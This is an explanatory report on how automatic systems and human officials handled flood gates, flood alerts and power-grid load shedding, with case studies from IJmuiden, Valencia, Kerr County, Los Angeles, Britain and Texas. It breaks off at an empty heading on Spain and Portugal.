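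### How a control fault flooded the canal at IJmuiden

Seven weeks before Storm Pia, another Rijkswaterstaat installation, the IJmuiden complex on the coast west of Amsterdam, failed in a way its operators did not recognise. The complex drains the North Sea Canal. Its sluice gates open at low tide to let water out and must shut before the tide comes back in.

At 03:52 on 2 November 2023, the control system switched to manual operation and left all seven gates fully open, according to NL Times' *Tech failure very nearly caused massive flood in Amsterdam city center* (2024), citing a Rijkswaterstaat report. As the tide rose, seawater poured into the canal. An alarm at the complex failed to sound, according to *Evaluatie hoogwater 2 november 2023*, an evaluation by AGV, the water board for the Amsterdam area, and Waternet, which carries out the board's work.

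The operators were in a control room at Schellingwoude, on the other side of Amsterdam, and could not see the gates. At 05:45 they noticed that the canal was about 20 centimetres too high and that they could operate the gates only by hand. They did not connect the two facts and blamed the high water on Storm Ciarán, which was hitting the coast that night.

The water board's staff had seen the rise at about 05:00. They were watching the level closely because one of their pumping stations, Zeeburg, can cut out if the water gets too low. The canal had risen 30 centimetres in three hours, and the only explanation they could find was that the sluices at IJmuiden were open. They telephoned Rijkswaterstaat at 06:06. A technician went to the complex and closed the gates by hand at about 07:25.

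The gates had been open to the sea for about three and a half hours, more than two of them before the telephone call. Quicker detection would therefore have saved more time than quicker repair. A fixed rule could detect the problem without advanced AI, by sounding an alarm through equipment separate from the main controls whenever the gates are open and the sea is higher than the canal.

The machine had in effect passed control to people without ensuring that they knew. The Maeslant crew was already on site and expecting a closure. The IJmuiden staff were supervising a routine operation remotely at night, and the storm gave them a believable but wrong explanation. The same authority ran both installations, so the different outcomes can't be explained by organisational competence alone.

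The two official accounts also differ in emphasis. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie incident spuikokers Spui- en Gemaalcomplex IJmuiden 2 november 2023* (2024) says that the parties acted as agreed and kept the water in Amsterdam from reaching a problematic height. Waternet/AGV report that their own staff departed from the protocol for raising the alarm, and that following it might have delayed the protection of the city. Rijkswaterstaat's statement may be true of the agreements between the organisations, but an alarm protocol that could delay the protection of the city needs changing.

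Rijkswaterstaat has since moved the controls to IJmuiden, where staff can see the gates. It has also stationed a contractor there around the clock and given operators more training. These changes should shorten a repeat of the incident, but they can't be relied on to prevent one, because the cause of the switch to manual was still unknown, according to NL Times.

Engineers can also choose what a gate does when its controls or power fail. The gates of the Hollandsche IJssel barrier can close without outside power because they drop under their own weight. At IJmuiden the fault left the gates where they were, which became dangerous once the tide turned. Closing by default isn't always safe, as the Maeslant barrier shows. A city should know what position its gates will be in if they fail, and which position would do more harm.

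### Closing Amsterdam's locks by hand

People operated Amsterdam's second line of defence. At 06:20 the water board's duty officer ordered a crew to close the locks and emergency barriers between the city's canals and the open water to the north, and then another line to the east. Nobody had closed these lines for 20 years. The protocol allowed six hours, and the crew finished in about three.

The effort was impressive, but it was not a strong argument for hand-operated barriers. The strong current snapped chains and broke a capstan, the winch used to haul a gate shut. Workers also found rotten wood and damaged concrete. Waternet/AGV explain that these barriers are meant to be closed as a precaution before the water rises, not against a rushing current.

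The last gates shut between 09:00 and 09:30, at least an hour and a half after IJmuiden had closed. The canals in the city rose no higher than 13 centimetres below the Dutch reference level, about 32 centimetres above normal. Waternet/AGV credit the closures with limiting the rise, but their effect is hard to separate from that of shutting the gates at IJmuiden. Homes in the Houthavens district, on water that Rijkswaterstaat manages, had water a few centimetres above their window frames.

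The water board's staff did better than the automatic system in one important respect. They used the speed of the water's rise to infer a cause that no instrument had reported, and acted before anyone had confirmed it. Rijkswaterstaat's operators, however, inferred the wrong cause. Human judgement helped that morning mainly because two groups were watching the same water independently.

### Predictive control of reservoirs and sewers

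The response in Amsterdam involved pumps as well as gates. The Zeeburg station kept pumping water out to a lake in the east, and the regional authorities agreed to limit pumping from the surrounding polders, the low-lying land that drains into the canals. They were deciding where to store water, where to send it and in what order. Operators of reservoirs and sewers face the same decisions, and a computer can work through far more combinations of gates and pumps than people in a meeting can.

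The usual method is model predictive control. The computer measures the current water levels, forecasts the inflow over a period called the horizon, and searches for the series of gate and pump settings that gives the best result over that period. It applies only the first setting. A few minutes or hours later, it measures again and recalculates the series, so it can correct for errors in the forecast.

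For a single reservoir, the model can be very simple. If V is the stored volume, I the inflow and R the release, then over a time step of length Δt:

V(next) = V(now) + (I − R)Δt

The computer has to keep V below the reservoir's capacity and R within what the outlets can pass. Within those limits, it minimises a weighted total of harms, which may include flooding downstream, water lost from the city's supply and wear on the gates. People choose the weight of each harm. If they give lost drinking water too much weight, the computer will keep the reservoir too full before a storm, even if its software has no faults.

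A hypothetical reservoir shows why the horizon matters. It has room for 3 million cubic metres of water. Its normal inflow is 50 cubic metres per second, and the river below it can safely carry 100. A storm will bring 300 cubic metres per second for six hours. If the reservoir releases only what the river can safely carry, it will have to store 4.32 million cubic metres, which is 1.32 million more than it has room for.

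The operator can make room by releasing water before the storm. At the safe release rate of 100 cubic metres per second, the reservoir loses 50 cubic metres per second more than it gains, so freeing 1.32 million cubic metres takes about seven hours and twenty minutes. A controller that looks only six hours ahead will start too late and leave a shortfall of 240,000 cubic metres. One that looks twelve hours ahead can prevent the flood without ever releasing more than the river can safely carry.

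Forecasts become less reliable further ahead, so a longer horizon isn't always better. If the storm misses the catchment, the city has lost 1.32 million cubic metres of water that it may want in the summer. It can judge this false alarm by the same cost-loss rule as the others. It can also let the controller release the first part of the water early, when a mistake would lose little water, and wait for a better forecast before releasing the rest.

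The model also has to describe accurately how the water moves. After the inflow at IJmuiden, wind, rain and the sudden surge kept water sloshing between the North Sea Canal and the canal to the Rhine, and Waternet/AGV found the levels hard to predict. A controller that treated the canals as a single tank with a level surface would have made the same errors faster. Constant recalculation corrects some of these errors, but if the model is badly wrong, the controller may keep opening and closing gates in response to waves.

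Sewer control needs much shorter time horizons, since rain can reach the pipes within minutes. Many older cities have combined sewers, which carry rainwater and sewage together. When these sewers fill up, they spill the mixture into rivers. Rain rarely falls evenly across a city, so one part of the network may spill while another still has room. A controller can reduce these spills by adjusting gates and pumps to use the empty space.

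A hypothetical sewer network has two basins that hold 10,000 cubic metres each and a treatment plant that removes nothing during the storm. If 14,000 cubic metres flow towards one basin and 4,000 towards the other, the first spills 4,000 without automated control. Control can prevent the spill by sharing the water between the basins. But if 20,000 flow towards each, the network spills 20,000 even with perfect control. In general, the smallest possible spill is the total inflow minus the total storage and whatever the treatment plant can take.

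This makes annual figures for smart sewers easy to misread. Suppose the invented network has ten of the uneven storms in a year and one of the extreme ones. Control cuts the annual spill by two-thirds, from 60,000 cubic metres to 20,000, but makes no difference in the worst storm. The river's water quality would improve greatly, but residents whose streets flood only in extreme rain would not benefit. A city considering such a system should ask for results storm by storm, compared with what the same storms would have done without it, because a comparison between years may only show that it rained less.

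Once a network is full, a controller can still choose where the excess water goes. It may be able to flood a park instead of a hospital, or delay the peak long enough for people to move. That decision favours some residents over others, and a computer can make it only using priorities that somebody has set. Dutch engineers set one such priority when they deliberately made the dike between Ramspol and IJsselmuiden lower than it might have been, so that in extreme conditions water will flow over it into the Kampereiland area and relieve the defences around the city of Kampen. Rijkswaterstaat notes that the law doesn't specifically require this overflow, and the agency is still working out how to secure it in law or policy.

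## Flood warnings and the decision to send them

When a city has no floodgate to close, it has to move people away from the water, usually starting with a message to their phones. Many countries use cell broadcast, in which phone masts transmit one message to every phone in range without needing anyone's number. Transmission is quick, and most of the delay comes earlier, while people decide whether to send a message, to whom and with what advice.

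### From rain gauge to phone

The Ministerio del Interior's *Directriz Básica de Planificación de Protección Civil ante el riesgo de inundaciones* (2026), which replaced a 1994 text, sets the rules for Spain's regional flood plans. Under these rules, automatic stations supply river and reservoir readings. The state weather agency, AEMET, issues yellow, orange or red warnings, and red means an extraordinary danger with possibly catastrophic effects. River basin authorities issue a separate notice when a river passes one of three thresholds, which they agree beforehand with the region's civil protection service based on the damage each flow or level would cause.

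Machines can do much of the work of producing a flood notice, though forecasters still judge the weather. People handle the steps that follow. Someone in the regional emergency service has to see the notice and understand it. Officials decide whether to declare an alert, and someone chooses the area and writes the advice. A technician then sends the message through ES-Alert, Spain's system for alerting mobile phones. Finally, residents have to receive the message, believe it and have somewhere safe to go.

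In the United States, warnings of the worst flash floods reach phones without a county official's approval. A forecaster at the National Weather Service issues the warning and labels the expected damage. If the label is "considerable" or "catastrophic", software sends the warning straight to phones in the area. Only this relay is automatic, although people often call the whole alert automatic. The advice is general, because a forecaster covering dozens of counties can't know which campsite has a safe way out. County officials can send their own alerts with evacuation orders, but someone must first write and authorise them.

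### Valencia, 29 October 2024

In Valencia every alert to the public needed local approval. The timeline below draws mainly on the court investigation, as reported in Ara's *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered* and Diari Valencia's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*. It involves two watercourses, the Magro and the Poio. The Magro runs through the inland towns of Utiel and Requena and fills the Forata reservoir. The Poio is a ravine that runs through crowded suburbs south of the city and is dry for most of the year.

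| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:36 | AEMET raises its weather warning to red |
| 13:00 | Cars are floating in the streets of Utiel |
| 17:00 | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 17:15 to 17:20 | Jorge Suárez, deputy director of emergencies, proposes an alert for the Utiel and Requena area |
| 17:00 to 18:00 | The 112 emergency line receives 2,438 calls |
| About 18:00 | The Poio ravine starts to overflow |
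| 18:36 | The committee decides to send an alert |
| 18:38 | A technician has a message ready |
| 18:43 | The river basin authority emails a warning about the Poio |
| After 19:00 | Mayors' calls and the first pictures alert the committee to the Poio |
| 20:11 | The first alert reaches phones |
| 20:57 | A second alert tells people to stay at home and go to higher floors |

Some of these times are uncertain. Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* puts the decision to send an alert at 17:45, almost an hour earlier than the newspaper's other reports. On either version, technical work was a tiny part of the delay. Nearly three hours passed between Suárez's proposal and the alert, but according to the judge, a technician validated the message in 2 minutes and 35 seconds.

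The committee spent the first two of those hours focused on the Forata dam. Its members feared that the dam would fail, and they discussed confining and then evacuating the people below it. Meanwhile the emergency line was taking about 40 calls a minute. The overloaded technicians who handled the information sat in the next room, and they didn't tell their superiors that another river, the Poio, had burst its banks.

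The river authority published its measurements online throughout and automatically emailed water levels to the emergency services. But Ara reported that a technician told the judge nobody in the emergency department had the job of watching the ravines. The emails therefore went to an inbox that no one was responsible for reading. The simplest improvement would have been an alarm in the committee room when the Poio passed a set level. It would not have required permission to address the public, and false alarms would have taken up only a few minutes of the committee's time.

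Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, argued that her government had lacked the information to warn people. Testimony from the head of the 112 service partly supports this. She said that she would have expected a special warning from the river authority, and that she did not hear its president, who attended the meeting remotely, mention the Poio. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, rejected the argument, citing the weather warnings, the emergency calls and the firefighters whom the region had sent out and then withdrawn. In a ruling quoted by Reuters, she said the problem did not lie "in the absence of information". The calls are the judge's strongest evidence, since thousands had come in before the river authority's email.

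### Who or what delayed the alert

Witnesses disagree about what happened after the committee decided to send an alert. One technician testified that Pradas had ordered staff to send nothing until she authorised it. Ara's *The judge considers that the Valencian government could have avoided deaths*, citing the public broadcaster RTVE, reported that technicians demanded the alert several times between 18:00 and 19:00, and that Pradas held it back until the region's president, Carlos Mazón, arrived.

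An adviser to Pradas told the judge almost the opposite. In Ara's *An advisor to Pradas says the alert was sent late*, he says Pradas took notes, pressed for speed and kept saying that the alert had to go out. He blamed the delay on a long argument over the wording between Suárez and José Miguel Basset, then head of the provincial fire service. The adviser had received a text of the alert by WhatsApp at 18:59 and was surprised that it took so long to be sent. His testimony calls for caution because his job was to film videos for Pradas's social media accounts, but investigators can check the 18:59 message.

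Both accounts can be partly true. Officials may have argued about the wording while the staff waited for the minister's permission, and either delay could have hidden the other. The judge has listed other causes, including drafting the text in Valencian, the region's other official language, and consulting the government's lawyers by phone. She also cited a message in which Mazón's chief of staff told Pradas not to confine the whole province. Mazón denies holding back the alert.

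If a bilingual text, a map of the areas and the lawyers' advice had already been on file, officials would only have had to decide whether to send the warning. But nobody could have determined in advance which river would flood, and the committee was wrong about that for about an hour.

According to Ara, Suárez's proposal at 17:20 concerned Utiel and Requena. An alert limited to that area would not have reached the suburbs along the Poio. The judge considers that a message sent at that time, advising people to move to higher floors, would have been fully effective. That conclusion holds if the committee had alerted the whole province, as it eventually did. A province-wide alert would have been reasonable under a red warning, but it was not the option under discussion.

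### When the advice is wrong

The message sent at 20:11 told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs. La Marea (2025) reported that the judge considered the alert late and its content wrong, since many victims died at home, in garages or in the street. Ara's *The water was up to his neck when they sent the alert* notes that many of the elderly victims lived on ground floors.

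*La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026) describes a later ruling in which the judge called confinement the wrong measure for ground floors and garages. People on the fourth floor are safest staying in, but people in ground-floor flats may drown if they do. A cell broadcast reaches both groups because it can't be targeted by floor. The wording therefore has to work for both, by telling people to leave basements, garages and ground floors, go up, and stay there.

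Suárez gave the court a handwritten draft, apparently from the committee room, that includes the words "stay home", a crossed-out "confine" and an instruction to move to a first floor, which in Spain is the one above street level. Pradas has said in a filing that the handwriting is hers, though the judge still wants an expert to test it. If the draft was written before 20:11, someone had written down the right advice but it was left out of the alert sent to phones.

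The 46-minute wait for the second alert may have led to deaths. The judge believes that the instruction to go to higher floors could have saved people in La Torre, a southern district of Valencia, if it had gone out before 20:57, according to elDiario.es' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios* (2026). Sending the 20:11 text sooner would have helped less than supporters of faster alerts assume, and an alert that only told everybody to stay at home could have kept some people where the water was about to rise. Speed and content need separate tests, and a city can test content in advance by showing its stored messages to people who live in basements, bungalows and tower blocks and asking what they would do.

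### The criminal case in late 2026

The judge is investigating Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, who was the region's senior emergencies official under her. In October 2026 the judge wrote that there were clear signs they could have prevented the deaths in La Torre. The provincial court has largely upheld the judge's decisions, according to López and Araque Conde (2026) in *La herida de la DANA sigue abierta dos años después*. Neither suspect has been convicted. Pradas now blames Argüeso over the calling of the committee and the alert, as Marco (2026) reported in *Se acabó la paz entre los imputados por la dana*.

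The regional high court refused in March 2026 to investigate Mazón over the disaster, and in September prosecutors were studying whether he had given false testimony to a parliamentary inquiry, according to El Plural's *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio* (2026). Barrionuevo (2026) reported in *Mazón vuelve a lavarse las manos con la DANA* that he told the judge he had no direct responsibility for the emergency and that Pradas was responsible for managing it.

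At the end of October the judge raised the death toll to 234, with five more cases under study, according to El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA eleva el recuento de víctimas mortales* (2026). She was still gathering evidence in late November, when Público's *La exconsellera Pradas se ofrece al juzgado para informar del audio filtrado* (2026) reported that Pradas had offered to tell the court about a leaked recording. The rulings so far are therefore an investigator's findings, which a trial could overturn.

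The region has since acted much faster. On 28 September 2025 it sent an alert at 15:28, shortly after AEMET declared a red warning and before the storm arrived, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment*. During another storm in October 2026, the regional government confined people in the south of Valencia province and the north of Alicante, Carro Javaloye (2026) reported in *Confinado el sur de Valencia y el norte de Alicante*. If officials approved these measures in the usual way, human approval need not be slow. But a recent catastrophe and a criminal investigation had given them reason to hurry. A city that has never had such a flood can't count on the same urgency, and it may fade in Valencia too.

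### Kerr County, Texas, 4 July 2025

Kerr County had the automatic relay that Valencia lacked, but more than 100 people still died there. Heavy rain fell overnight on the upper Guadalupe River, a popular area for summer camps and holiday cabins. At 1:14 a.m. the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning serious enough to go directly to phones and weather radios. At 4:03 a.m. it sent a flash flood emergency, its most severe category, the same way.

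The county's own messages took longer. At 4:22 a firefighter near the river asked the dispatcher to alert Hunt residents through CodeRED, a local service that calls and texts people. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received a CodeRED message about an hour later, and others not until mid-morning. The county could also have sent its own alert to every phone in the area through the federal system, but did not during those hours.

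Automation gained a lot of time here. The first warning came more than three hours before the firefighter's request, when most people could still have walked uphill. But a phone alert works only if the phone is on, has a signal and wakes somebody who then acts. Phone coverage in the river valley was patchy, and the county had no flood sirens on its stretch of the river, though officials had discussed them for years. At Camp Mystic, where 27 campers and counsellors died, the children had no phones and depended on adults to receive the warning and move them.

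The early alert was also easy to discount, because people in that part of Texas receive many flash flood warnings and most are not followed by flooding where they live. A message at 1:14 that the river might flood gives people less reason to act than one at 4:22 from someone who can see it rising. Local staff could have supplied what the alert lacked by confirming the flood and telling people where it was and which way to go. In Kerr County, their message should have followed the automatic one within minutes, without waiting for a supervisor's approval.

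### An evacuation alert for ten million people

Los Angeles County made the opposite error six months earlier. On the afternoon of 9 January 2025, while several wildfires were burning, officials prepared an evacuation warning for neighbourhoods near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge. The message went to phones across the county, which has about ten million residents. A correction followed some 20 minutes later, but some phones kept receiving copies of the warning over the next day.

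The operator had apparently drawn the right area. The office of US Representative Robert Garcia investigated and concluded that a network fault had probably stopped the map outline from transferring from the county's software to the federal alert system, which then defaulted to the entire county. A person had approved the alert, but this did not prevent the error because the screen showed a different area from the one that received the alert.

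Two simple rules would have limited the harm. Software can block an evacuation message that has no outline attached, and require a second confirmation when an alert is about to reach a hundred times more people than the operator selected. Naming the neighbourhoods in the message could also have helped. The message said only that the warning applied to "your area", so people 50 kilometres away couldn't tell that it wasn't meant for them.

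Fear of repeating such a mistake might make officials slower to send real alerts, and in the same week the county sent one late. The Eaton Fire started on the evening of 7 January, but residents of western Altadena got their evacuation order only in the early hours of the next morning. Nearly all of the fire's victims died there. The late order was much worse than the false alert, which briefly alarmed millions of people. A county that tightens its procedures after a false alert should check that it has not added another approval step for real ones.

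### What AI forecasts add

AI has so far done more to improve flood forecasts than decisions about sending warnings. The best-known work is Google's river model, described in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024, *Nature*). Most of the world's rivers have no gauge, so forecasters have little data for adjusting their models to those rivers. Nearing and colleagues trained a neural network on records from 5,680 gauges, along with weather data and features of each river basin such as size, slope and soil. The network learned how different kinds of basins turn rain into flow, so it could predict the flow of rivers that were not in its training data.

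Researchers tested the neural network on gauges withheld from training and compared it with GloFAS, the main European system for global flood forecasting. For extreme floods, the network's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or better. The network also predicted floods of a size that occurs once in five years about as accurately as GloFAS predicted those that occur every year. The five-day warning is a large gain for a city on a big river with no gauges upstream, because it allows enough time to move patients, livestock and pumps.

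The model would have done little for Valencia, because it predicts daily flow and only about an hour separated safety from disaster in the Poio ravine. Valencia already had a general forecast, since the red warning came more than twelve hours before the alert. Its officials needed to know within minutes which ravine was filling.

Newer models are designed to forecast this kind of flood. In March 2026 Google added forecasts of flash floods in cities, up to 24 hours ahead. Few streets have water gauges, so the company used its Gemini language model to extract past floods from news reports and trained the forecasting model on those. A flood that no journalist covered appears in the data as a day without flooding, which also distorts the model's measured error rate.

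The rarity of floods is a harder problem than lead time. Suppose a model catches 80% of flash floods in a district, raises a false alarm on 1% of safe days, and the district floods on one day in a thousand. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, it would catch eight floods, miss two and raise about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. A duty officer could still use the model every day to decide when to call in a crew or clear the drains, but few residents would put up with three or four needless phone alarms a year when a real flood comes only every few years.

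The same figures suggest how to judge Dublin City Council's planned pilot of an AI flood warning system. Lead time is easy to publish, but the council should also count false alarms and missed floods. It should record how long staff take to act on each warning, because an extra hour of lead time doesn't help residents if staff spend it looking for someone to approve the message.

### Which alerts a machine could send

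The main argument for automatic alerts is that they don't have to wait for officials to decide. If Valencia had given officials ten minutes to veto the alert instead of requiring their approval, the alert that was ready at 18:38 would have reached phones at 18:48, about 83 minutes earlier than it did and before the hour in which most victims disappeared.

That calculation overstates the benefit of automation. At 18:38 the committee had not yet learned about the Poio, and a technician testified that staff discarded an early message about the Forata reservoir and prepared another for the entire province. If the 18:38 draft was still the early one, a system that sent warnings unless someone vetoed them would have sent the wrong warning on time. The trigger has to be a measurement of the water itself, or of something close to it, and each trigger should have its own warning area and text.

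A red weather warning is the easiest trigger, since it already exists and would have given Valencia half a day's notice. But it covers large areas and gives little indication of where the water will go. An alert at breakfast might have kept people off the roads that evening, or they might have forgotten it by then. A river gauge is more specific. An alert tied to the Poio's overflow at about 18:00 would have given the suburbs roughly an hour before the deadliest period began, though less in the places that flooded first. Emergency calls could serve as a backup, since 2,438 calls in an hour is itself evidence of an emergency. A rule could at least alert the committee to a sudden surge in calls from one district.

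Under Spain's April 2026 directive, automatic measurements and agreed thresholds produce a notice to officials, but the regional civil protection authorities still declare the alert, based on the expected effect on the population and their own protocols. Flood plans must include ES-Alert as one of their channels. The river authority and the region must stay in continuous contact until a flood ends, which addresses one of the gaps in Valencia. The directive also correctly advises people to shelter on upper floors where possible and, if their home is flooding, to leave basements, ground floors and garages as soon as they can.

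Keeping the declaration with the regions is defensible for evacuation and confinement, which restrict people's movements and can themselves endanger them. It is harder to defend for a message that only tells people near a rising ravine to go upstairs. A household can follow that advice in a few minutes, and officials can withdraw it. It also avoids the doubt about legal powers that reportedly held Pradas back, because advice doesn't confine anyone. Since the directive leaves the details to regional protocols, a region could probably pre-authorise such a message in its plan, with the threshold, area and wording fixed in advance and a short time for the duty officer to veto it.

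Even a perfectly triggered alert helps only some of the people at risk. Visitors may not be able to read it, older people may not have a suitable phone, and people in bungalows, like the tornado survivors in Georgia, may have nowhere safe to go. Automatic alerts also don't replace direct calls to the people who can knock on doors. Lorena Silvent, the mayor of Catarroja, told the judge that the emergency service never called her, and the alert arrived while rescues were already under way, according to *La alcaldesa de Catarroja relata a la jueza de la dana* (Marco, 2026). A system that sends phone alerts automatically could also call mayors at the same time.

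Someone would still have to maintain the gauges, review the thresholds and watch the ravines on stormy nights. The Spanish government approved the directive on condition that its measures not increase staffing or pay, so any region that wants a person monitoring the ravines will have to reassign someone from other work.

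## Grid failures: what must be automatic and what officials still choose

A late flood alert can still save some people, but a power grid that suddenly loses much of its supply can collapse before anyone reads the first alarm. Grid operators therefore make most of their emergency decisions months or years ahead, as equipment settings. They make the rest on the day, mainly when a shortage lasts for hours or they can see dangerous weather coming.

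### Why the frequency falls

Most large power stations generate electricity with heavy machines that spin in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When a station fails, the other machines supply the missing energy from their own motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

The speed of the fall depends on how much energy the machines hold. Engineers measure this with the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which the machines could supply the system's full capacity from their motion alone. Energy of motion rises with the square of speed, so losing 1% of speed gives up about 2% of the energy. This is why a 2 appears in the formula:

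Rate of change of frequency = f0 × deficit / (2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and the deficit is the missing supply as a fraction of system capacity. On a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds, a 10% deficit makes the frequency fall by 50 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.625 Hz a second. Britain starts disconnecting customers at 48.8 Hz. This grid would reach that level in about two seconds, which is too soon for anyone to understand the problem and approve a response.

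The formula gives only the initial rate. Batteries and generators that respond automatically slow the fall, and some motors draw less power as the frequency drops. But wind turbines and solar panels connect through electronics, so they usually add little inertia. If H were 2 instead of 4, the same deficit would lower the frequency to 48.8 Hz in about one second.

### How automatic load shedding works

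Load shedding means deliberately cutting power to some customers so that the whole grid doesn't collapse. It is the last resort, after generators and batteries under contract have raised their output. Relays in local substations continuously measure the grid's frequency. If it drops below a relay's setting, the relay opens a circuit breaker to disconnect one or more feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to the surrounding streets. Other relays have lower settings and act only if the frequency keeps falling. Once the frequency has recovered, the national control room tells the local network companies when to reconnect people.

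E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by a committee of government, the regulator and industry, lists nine stages in which relays disconnect demand in England and Wales as the grid's frequency falls. The first stage disconnects 5% of demand at 48.8 Hz, the second another 5% at 48.75 Hz and the third 10% at 48.7 Hz. By the last, at 47.8 Hz, the relays will have cut 60% in total. Until 2007 the stages extended down to 47.0 Hz, but engineers moved them closer together because they feared the lowest ones would act too late.

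Closely spaced settings can disconnect more demand than necessary. Suppose each relay and breaker in the example above take 0.2 seconds to act. By the time the first stage has cut anyone off, the frequency has fallen to about 48.68 Hz, which is below the second and third settings too. All three stages therefore operate, disconnecting 20% of demand to cover a 10% deficit. The frequency then rises, and generators have to reduce their output quickly to stop it rising too far. Half of these disconnections are in effect false alarms, but engineers accept them because failing to disconnect enough demand could black out the country.

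### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

On a Friday afternoon in August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's own protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, but generators that should have kept running did not, and Britain's relays had to act. The energy regulator Ofgem describes the sequence in its investigation, *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

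| Time after the strike | Event | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Hornsea 1 wind farm, a steam turbine at Little Barford power station and some small generators drop out, a loss of about 1,130 MW | Falling |
| Almost immediately | Another 350 to 430 MW of small generators disconnect because the frequency is falling so fast | Falling |
| 25 seconds | Reserves stop the fall | 49.1 Hz |
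| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down, and more small generators drop out | Falls to 49 Hz, then lower |
| Soon afterwards | Relays disconnect 892 MW of demand | 48.8 Hz |
| About 90 seconds | Staff shut down Little Barford's second gas turbine for safety | Recovering |
| Within 5 minutes | Extra generation restores the balance | 50 Hz |
| Within 45 minutes | All customers have power again | 50 Hz |

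The grid operator held reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW and had lost nearly twice that before the relays acted. The first of nine stages cut off 1.15 million customers, who accounted for about 4% of demand, and the frequency rose back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds. The other eight stages did not trigger. Nobody knows how far the failure would have spread without the relays, but Ofgem considered the cuts inevitable once so much generation was lost.

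The relays also disconnected some supply, because many feeders now have solar panels and small generators on them as well as customers. The relays removed 892 MW of demand, but net demand on the national grid fell by only about 350 MW, apparently because some 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time. Some of the disconnected generators were under contract to help restore the frequency.

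Load shedding cut power to two hospitals, Newcastle airport and some water pumping stations. Both hospitals switched to back-up generators, and the airport had power again within minutes. At one water company, booster pumps failed to switch to back-up power automatically, which lowered water pressure for about 3,000 customers.

The trains' own protection systems disrupted the railways more than the relays did. Twenty-nine trains shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, even though their overhead power supply was still on. Drivers could restart some, but 22 needed a technician. E3C counted 371 cancelled services and 873 delayed ones. An oil refinery whose safety systems shut it down took several weeks to return to full operation. In those cases, the disruption far outlasted the five-minute disturbance because somebody had chosen a cautious setting without considering how long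 a restart would take.

Small generators had a similar problem. Many had a safety rule that disconnected them if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz a second, because a rapid change can mean that a generator has been cut off from the grid. Each disconnection made sense for that generator, but together they deepened the shortage. E3C estimates that small generators accounted for 1,300 to 1,500 MW of the supply lost that afternoon, about as much as the two large plants.

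Britain could have avoided the cuts by paying for more reserves. According to E3C, reserve and response services already cost over £270 million a year, and losses of this kind had caused only one similar event in the previous 25 years. Occasional cuts of under an hour may well cost the country less than keeping larger reserves every day. But it would make sense to check first that the existing reserves work. Ofgem found that reserves due to respond within ten seconds delivered 17% less than they should have, and that the grid operator had no robust way of checking them.

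### Texas, February 2021

In Texas the shortage grew slowly enough for people to act. Extreme cold disabled power stations and gas supplies, and before dawn on 15 February 2021 the grid's frequency fell towards the level at which generators disconnect to avoid damage. Operators at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered local utilities to cut off customers.

ERCOT later said that the grid had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from collapse, and a member of Congress asked it to explain that figure in written questions published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). Generators could disconnect after nine minutes below 59.4 Hz, and the frequency had been below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds when it recovered, which left 4 minutes and 37 seconds. The lowest frequency was 59.3 Hz, according to Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*, a presentation for NERC, the body that sets North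 American grid standards. The automatic relays were set to start at roughly that level. The frequency could therefore have stayed just above most of their settings until the nine minutes ran out, so the operators' orders probably saved the grid.

Those orders kept the grid running but left millions of people in the cold. An average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half of the grid's record winter demand, was out of service for more than two days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW, which FERC, the federal energy regulator, calls the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. They lasted 70.5 hours in total, according to Coleman. The state health department later counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from the cold.

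The power cuts were supposed to rotate between groups of customers. Oncor, the largest utility affected, aimed to move them every 15 to 30 minutes, according to the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*. But CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of people in the city had no power for several days.

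A hypothetical utility shows why rotation failed. It normally supplies 100 MW. Feeders with hospitals, waterworks and other critical users take 30 MW, and the utility must leave another 25 MW connected so that the automatic relays still have load to cut. That leaves 45 MW to share the outages. If ERCOT orders a 5 MW cut, each feeder in this group is off about a ninth of the time, and with a 30 MW cut, two-thirds of the time. With a 45 MW cut, they are all off for as long as the cut lasts, while everyone else keeps their power.

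NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* (2022) describes this conflict. It adds that feeders reserved for the relays grew to far more than their required share of the remaining load, which could have made an automatic cut too large. In the invented utility, a 30 MW cut raises that share from 25% to 36%. Texas RE, the state's reliability organisation, reports in *Update on Winter 2021 Event* (2021) that some real utilities disconnected reserved feeders by hand to meet their orders.

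ERCOT decided how much power to cut in total, and each utility was responsible for a fixed percentage. The shares included 6.79% for CPS Energy and 3.71% for Austin Energy, another city-owned utility (S&P Global, 2021), or about 1,360 MW and 740 MW at the peak. A utility with many critical feeders has fewer people among whom to rotate its cuts, so fixed shares do not treat utilities equally in practice.

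Some cuts also made the shortage worse. Texas RE notes that the disconnected circuits included natural gas facilities that nobody had identified as critical. Without electricity, they could send less gas to power stations, which then produced less electricity. An automated system using the same feeder list would have made the same mistake sooner. Texas has since required gas companies to identify critical sites to the utilities, an administrative change that will probably help more in the next freeze than better software.

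### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

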